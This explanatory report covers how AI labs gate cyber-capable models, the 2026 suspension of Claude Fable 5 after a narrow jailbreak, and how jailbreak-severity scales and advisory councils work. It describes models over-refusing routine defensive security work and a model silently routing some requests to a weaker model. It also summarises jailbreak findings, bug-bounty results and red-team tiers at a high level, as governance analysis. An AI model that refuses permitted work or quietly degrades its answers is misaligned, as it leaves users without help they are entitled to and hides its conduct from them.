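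After an organisation is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it must then be active for each request. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers. Security companies that want to serve customers need to join a separate partner programme.

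### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven outside partners would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

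The aim was to give these defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

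The Cyber Verification Program was for a wider group of security professionals whose work the ordinary safeguards interrupted. At first it had one level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, each including a Mythos model, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026). Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

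| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Verification and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, secure code review, patch validation | Identity or organisation checks; a security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval with stronger verification |
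| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Identity or business check and a description of the work; target of two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices; target of two weeks |
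| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | In-depth review with the US government; no target |

Anthropic lets independent researchers with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, but only for a limited set of tasks. OpenAI also limits such researchers' tasks, and it does not give them reduced refusals on its newest models.

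Anthropic's bans in every tier include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to users), damage to the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban will mostly catch careless attackers. Anthropic also normally requires programme members to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

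Anthropic may turn down an organisation that does genuine security work because of where it operates or whom it works for. In an earlier version of its guide, from October, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### What defenders report

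Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August. The November blog post about the one-line fix received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. KIberblick took this as a sign that others had the same problem, though votes on a post are weak evidence of how common refusals are.

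van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, gives a first-hand account of getting through the process as an individual. In September, a classifier interrupted a programming session with Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer points out that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never wrote can set them off. He applied to the programme and had access the same day. He was applying for the old single level, however, and defensive access is the easiest kind to get.

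Anthropic says Red Team Access reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Approved users can still be refused under both companies' schemes. Anthropic warns that permitted work may still be blocked, and OpenAI tells approved users to report unexpected blocks on clearly defensive requests to its support staff. Neither company's applicant guide gives approval rates.

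Some partners are much happier. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. His comment comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and SpecterOps is a partner in the scheme, so the comment is better evidence of what the model can do for a well-placed firm than of what most defenders experience.

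### Changes that followed from practitioners' input

Council members can examine a proposed rule and recommend another, while participants in an access scheme influence a lab by complaining when the model blocks them. Participants rarely see the attacks that a safeguard prevents, so a lab that responded only to their complaints would tend to loosen its safeguards.

The most direct response to complaints was a change in OpenAI's specialised cyber models. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted users, but it responded to only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. Its successor responded to 95.0%, and OpenAI says this improvement addressed feedback from security researchers who had met persistent refusals. OpenAI designed the test and reported the motive itself, but the change is large and matches what the researchers wanted.

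Complaints also changed a safeguard unrelated to hacking. Anthropic had disclosed deep in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would silently route some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company moved to make the practice more transparent after researchers and other users objected. These critics had no advisory role and had objected publicly after reading the system card.

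Customers had a more deliberate part in redesigning Anthropic's monitoring. Starting with Fable 5, the company kept users' data for 30 days, because an attacker can spread an operation across many sessions and accounts. Many regulated businesses found that difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company developed with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search the data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, with no human review by Anthropic.

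This is the best-supported case of practitioners shaping a safeguard, because the customers also described their part in it. One industry group said eight of its members helped define who holds the data and the encryption keys, and when a person may look at the records. Anthropic selected and published these statements, but they are specific enough to show that the consultation was more than a formality.

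Advice from large buyers influenced Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that these buyers had chosen to take part, so their views may not be typical of other customers. These buyers gained more control over their data, and their own staff will now judge warnings about their employees and AI agents. They know their systems better than Anthropic does, but they may also have reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

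### Do the schemes favour large firms?

Selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in an industry where firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Large participants may also gain influence. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, suggested that banks and security vendors could use the scheme to shape how AI cyber tools are governed before these tools become common.

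Independent researchers have some reason to complain. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some may have access as an exception. Anthropic also reserves exploit development for organisations. So a bug bounty hunter, who earns money by reporting flaws to the companies affected, can get help validating a flaw but can't apply for the tier meant for turning it into an exploit.

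Small firms have a better chance of getting access than individuals. A testing company without industry accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publicly describes its services, has two testers with recognised certificates and can document recent work. A one-person firm would not meet the two-tester requirement, but it could still apply if it had recently been credited in its own name for an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws.

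There are security reasons for these conditions. An organisation can restrict access to managed devices, check its employees' backgrounds and remove someone who misuses a tool, whereas an individual may have nobody else watching the account. But large organisations' accounts can also be misused. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen enterprise customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring.

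The labs reply that they are widening access in other ways. OpenAI says its credits are meant to help teams without round-the-clock security staff, and argues that defenders can benefit through companies they already use. Its partner programme lets firms such as Accenture, Cisco and Sophos build the cyber models into their products and services, but OpenAI does not let them give customers access to the underlying models.

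In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues that the risk is highest when a user can direct the model, and much lower when the user receives only a finished result, such as a patch. In August, the company therefore began running Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product for enterprise customers and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. In October, it added free, regular scans for open-source projects.

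These offers should help a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and mainly wants to know what to fix. They do much less for an independent researcher who suspects a new kind of flaw and needs to direct the model, follow up on odd results and try again. The labs will also hear less from these researchers about how the strongest cyber tools behave, because fewer of them can use those tools. OpenAI could correct for this by including independent researchers on the Frontier Risk Council, whose members it has not named.

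## What happened when defenders and the US government disagreed about Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, three days after launch because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. About 100 security professionals objected that the model had only done ordinary defensive work. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard that blocks more of that work. These defenders were protesting in public rather than advising from a council, but the dispute shows that practitioners and officials can judge the same behaviour differently.

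### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the only thing preventing the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

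The safeguards did well in the company's tests. SC Media reported that an automated attacker, which could try again whenever it was blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. They did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks.

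Many defenders thought the safeguards were too strict. Some complained publicly that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

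The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

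### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order on X the following day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon was a serious problem.

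Officials who could not rule out something worse than Amazon's examples had a reason to suspend Fable 5 while they investigated, regardless of how dangerous those examples were. The examples involved flaws that were already known, so they could not show whether the same approach would also reveal flaws that no other model could find. Anthropic's reply that weaker models could find the same flaws shows that Amazon had obtained little from Fable 5, but a determined attacker might obtain more.

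The government may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, added that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. But these concerns were about who had access to Mythos, so they don't explain why the public had to lose Fable 5 as well.

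The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. The company did dispute that the finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing the models. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. Anthropic then took more than two weeks to produce a fix that officials would accept. If 90 minutes was too short for any adequate fix, Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models, which is roughly what Sacks said it had refused to do.

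### The defenders' case

On 14 June, Alex Stamos published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Stamos was once Facebook's chief security officer and is now chief product officer at Corridor, a security startup. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", was addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and about 100 by the next day. They included Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos; Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, which tests software for flaws; and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

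Katie Moussouris, another signatory, made the most detailed argument, because Anthropic had privately asked her to review Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, she wrote that defenders need a model to fix flawed code, explain why the fix matters and write tests that confirm it works. A model can't repair a flaw without first finding it. She concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully remove the behaviour, and that any attempt "would only weaken the model for defense".

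The signatories also argued that the order took a tool from defenders but would do little to stop attackers. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same work as Fable 5.

Stamos thought Fable 5 had alarmed the White House because it could write a proof of concept, which is code that shows a flaw is real. He told Axios, for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, that such code can give attackers a blueprint but also helps security teams protect their systems. He said only the Mythos models could turn it into a fully autonomous attack. The disagreement was about the blurry boundary between validating a flaw and exploiting it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use that boundary to separate their access tiers.

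Moussouris had seen an export rule restrict defenders before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to the items they control. The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

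Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it was reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government at the time, and either could have repeated the tests.

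Many of the signatories also had interests at stake, since they worked for security vendors or large software companies, which benefit from having the strongest models for their own products and networks. Moussouris's company helps clients handle vulnerability reports, although she told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

Most signatories probably had not read Amazon's report either. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore good evidence that experienced defenders consider such requests routine, but weak evidence about what Amazon had found.

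Some of the executives who signed had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Their positions are consistent if they believed Fable 5's safeguards held back the most dangerous abilities, but the administration doubted that they did.

Amazon also had mixed interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose if Anthropic suffered. But The Next Web wrote that Jassy's decision to take the finding to senior officials had raised questions about commercial rivalry. No published evidence shows that rivalry was the motive, and Jassy's remark about all frontier models is evidence against it.

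### Anthropic's objection to the standard

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour instead of a wide range. The company had said at launch that it could not prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to keep easily found jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and use monitoring to catch attackers who got through. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier lab could release a new model.

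Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it said the order contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". In his view, it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems whose users only send requests over the internet. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later, so the dispute ended with a technical fix and without a ruling on those powers.

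### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials from several agencies. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). But the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its first changes inadequate, and Anthropic then made more. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

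Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, but Anthropic did not claim that much. Anthropic wrote that when an attempt does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's reported rejection of the first changes doesn't necessarily contradict this, since strong safeguards can still have a specific gap. But it is unclear why that gap justified withdrawing the model when the government's own testers apparently rated its original safeguards so highly.

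Independent testing later supported the general claim. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI ran these tests after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they are not direct evidence about the version that the government suspended. But they suggest that by July the government had demanded a stricter safeguard from one of the better-protected labs while models with weaker safeguards remained available.

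The signatories got the model back, but on terms that many of them would have opposed. They had argued that fixing flawed code was legitimate work, and the new classifier made that work harder. It also flags more harmless requests, as Moussouris had warned. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier interrupts defenders only occasionally or makes the model unreliable for daily work.

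When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so defenders still get an answer from a capable model. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the classifier gives little protection against someone finding flaws of that kind. It gives more protection if the same technique would reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published evidence that the technique would do so.

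The suspension also made some customers less willing to depend on American models. Andrew Bloster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that there was a "chilling effect" because security leaders had seen a model launch and then disappear from the global market. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on US models.

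When access was restored, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share information about significant jailbreaks quickly. Officials may therefore raise similar objections before a future launch, when defenders do not yet depend on the model but also know too little about it to respond.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

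Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was, so Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July. The scale combines scores on four criteria to rate a finding as informative only (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

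| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
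| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the lab can't fix soon and a single answer that is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

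In Anthropic's example of this first rule, a jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the old Log4Shell flaw rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the other models are right. The technique would score highly for discoverability because the press described it within days, but that would not affect the rating.

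Anthropic would have won the June argument under this scale, which is a reason to examine the scale carefully. The rating depends heavily on which examples the assessor compares. An official could argue that the known flaws in Amazon's report were too easy to reveal any difference between Fable 5 and weaker models, and ask for a test on harder flaws. Practitioners could help choose examples difficult enough to show whether a jailbreak gives attackers something new.

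The CJS scale also doesn't measure how much a fix would disrupt legitimate use. Two jailbreaks could have the same rating even if Anthropic could block one without users noticing and the other only by refusing thousands of legitimate requests. The signatories complained mainly about the second kind of fix, so a lab would need to consider that disruption separately from the rating when deciding what to block.

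A lab may also rate jailbreaks of its own models too leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but point out that labs like to boast about how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to understate successful attacks. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and eventually want an outside organisation to receive and grade reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs and might benefit from such an arrangement, but his complaint comes from experience. He and Barton-Cooper write that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and don't guarantee that they will act.

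Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme offers no payment, but its terms are unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other labs whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 suspension.

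In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The Forum modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws. Its criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely match the first three in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all belong to the Forum, so its proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than a scale published by one company. It would help in a dispute like the one in June only if governments accepted it too.

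### What a standing council could have done

No published account describes an advisory council in the dispute, so any judgement about what one could have achieved is inference. The clearest opportunity was before launch, when working defenders on a council could have tried their routine tasks on Fable 5. They might have noticed that the safeguards treated similar repair work inconsistently. Anthropic could then have decided whether to allow such work openly or block it more thoroughly, and explained its choice to the government before anyone called the inconsistency a jailbreak.

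A council could also have provided a quicker and broader second opinion. Anthropic asked one outside expert, Moussouris, to review Amazon's report, and her politics became part of the dispute. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, cited an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her might have worsened tensions. Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the US cybersecurity agency in 2020, publicly vouched for her analysis, which did not ease the tensions.

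A group of reviewers with different political backgrounds, appointed and bound by confidentiality agreements before the dispute, would have been harder to dismiss on those grounds. They could have published a joint opinion on whether the behaviour was routine and recorded any disagreement. Officials might still have distrusted them because Anthropic would have chosen them. If most were defenders, they would also have shared the signatories' interest in fewer refusals. Including people who investigate attacks or represent likely victims would have made the group more credible.

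Even a credible council might have had little effect on 12 June. Ninety minutes is barely enough time to gather a group and read a technical report, let alone test the finding on other models. Anthropic already had well-connected advisers on its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, including a former Republican senator. Axios' account of the negotiations names the company's policy chief and a co-founder, but no member of that council.

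The government had access to relevant advice too, since Moussouris sits on the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She wrote that nobody had expected the order. If the department did not consult its own adviser, it might not have waited for a council chosen by Anthropic. A council would have had a better chance of influencing the decision if Anthropic and the government had agreed in advance when to consult it and how long to wait for its answer.

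## What can a lab's advisory council change, and what can it not?

An advisory council can change a product while the company is still deciding how to build it, but no frontier lab is known to have given its council the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, that power belongs to the company's leadership and the board of the nonprofit that controls it. An outside adviser who objects to a release has to persuade one of them, and may not get to speak to either.

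### How an objection could get lost at OpenAI

If a member of the Frontier Risk Council tries a new OpenAI model and concludes that its planned safeguards are too weak, what happens next depends on two OpenAI documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the company's rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*. The rulebook dates from April 2025, but OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

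Someone must first ask the adviser for an opinion. Under the governance framework, OpenAI "may solicit" outside input. Under the rulebook, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, "may opt" to have independent experts assess the evidence it receives, in which case their opinions become part of the analysis it reviews. If the adviser instead objects in a meeting with product staff, neither document requires those staff to pass the objection on.

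The Safety Advisory Group then considers separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group might respond to the objection by recommending more monitoring rather than a delay. The group's chair has the final say on its recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

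An adviser can also be right about the danger and still lose the argument because of a competitor. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

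At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. That person can also act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, a rule OpenAI added so that the group could not "filibuster" a decision.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati left OpenAI in 2024, before the current rulebook, so her testimony concerns an older process.

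The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee may be the best place for the adviser's objection because directors deciding safety and security matters must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. This rule comes from the agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. But neither framework gives an outside adviser a way to take an objection to the committee.

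The committee has used its power. In November 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever held back a release, citing confidentiality (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He later testified in the Musk case that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quoted this testimony in a September report. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or whether outside advice played any part.

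The same report found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The report comes from a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, but the concern is reasonable, since part-time directors without staff would depend on the company to tell them what outsiders had said. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and has evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he may notice problems that a less technical director would miss.

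An adviser's best chance of changing a decision may be to persuade someone inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model because its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An outside adviser usually needs the help of staff researchers to repeat a test and to learn who is about to make the decision.

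Even finding the right person to persuade may be difficult. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI weakened its commitments when it wrote the governance framework. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking that framework, but its firmer promises to work with outside testers are in the rulebook. The difference between the two documents is smaller than the group suggests, because the rulebook's promises are also conditional. OpenAI will seek outside testing if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Neither the framework nor the rulebook gives advisers a right to be heard.

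### The chains at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Labs' safety policies commonly include plans for internal and external oversight, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But external oversight can mean very different things, and labs often revise these policies.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and any outside feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A written objection was therefore more likely to reach the people who oversee the chief executive than under OpenAI's rules. But Anthropic did not have to ask for outside feedback before every decision. It rewrote the policy in February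 2026 and added outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, this council is internal, so an outside adviser could try to influence its members but had no vote.

### The well-being council and adult mode

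OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, after the council's first in-person meeting the week before. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company wrote that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The post surprised OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. It isn't known whether anyone had mentioned the plan at the council's meeting the week before.

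OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed it, although the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

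The members had good reason to worry about minors. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's age detection system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate that high could have let about 12 million of them into adult mode. No report says whether OpenAI gave the council these figures. Without them, members could warn that some teenagers would get through but could not estimate how many.

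In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode but said it was still coming. On 26 March, it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the council. AFP mentions opposition from employees and investors but not from the council, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits advisers as well. OpenAI's stated reason resembles the council's warning about emotional dependence, but employees had also warned about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, and investors saw a risk to the company's reputation with little commercial benefit. OpenAI was also cutting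 back on side projects and closed its Sora video app the same week.

The order of events suggests that publicity may have helped. The council objected privately in January, and OpenAI kept the plan. By the time the Journal reported the objection, the company had postponed the launch but still intended to go ahead. It shelved the plan after the report. If publicity did help, the council's advice became more effective only because someone disclosed it.

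The council had more visible influence on how OpenAI built its parental controls. Before launch, OpenAI asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents whose teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says their answers shaped the tone of the messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council's experts with helping to prepare a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI wanted to launch both features and the experts helped improve them, but they told the company not to launch adult mode at all.

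### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's advisory council failed before it could give any advice. On 26 March 2019, the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon withdrew. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

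Anthropic might have benefited from a politically mixed group of reviewers in its dispute with the US government over Fable 5, but Google's experience shows such a group is hard to assemble. A member who makes a council more credible to one audience may make it unacceptable to another. Google also gave its council a very broad subject, so critics could reasonably ask why these eight people should advise on it. A lab can more easily defend choosing a penetration tester to advise on penetration testing.

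Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that was effective for several years. In 2019, the board publicly recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

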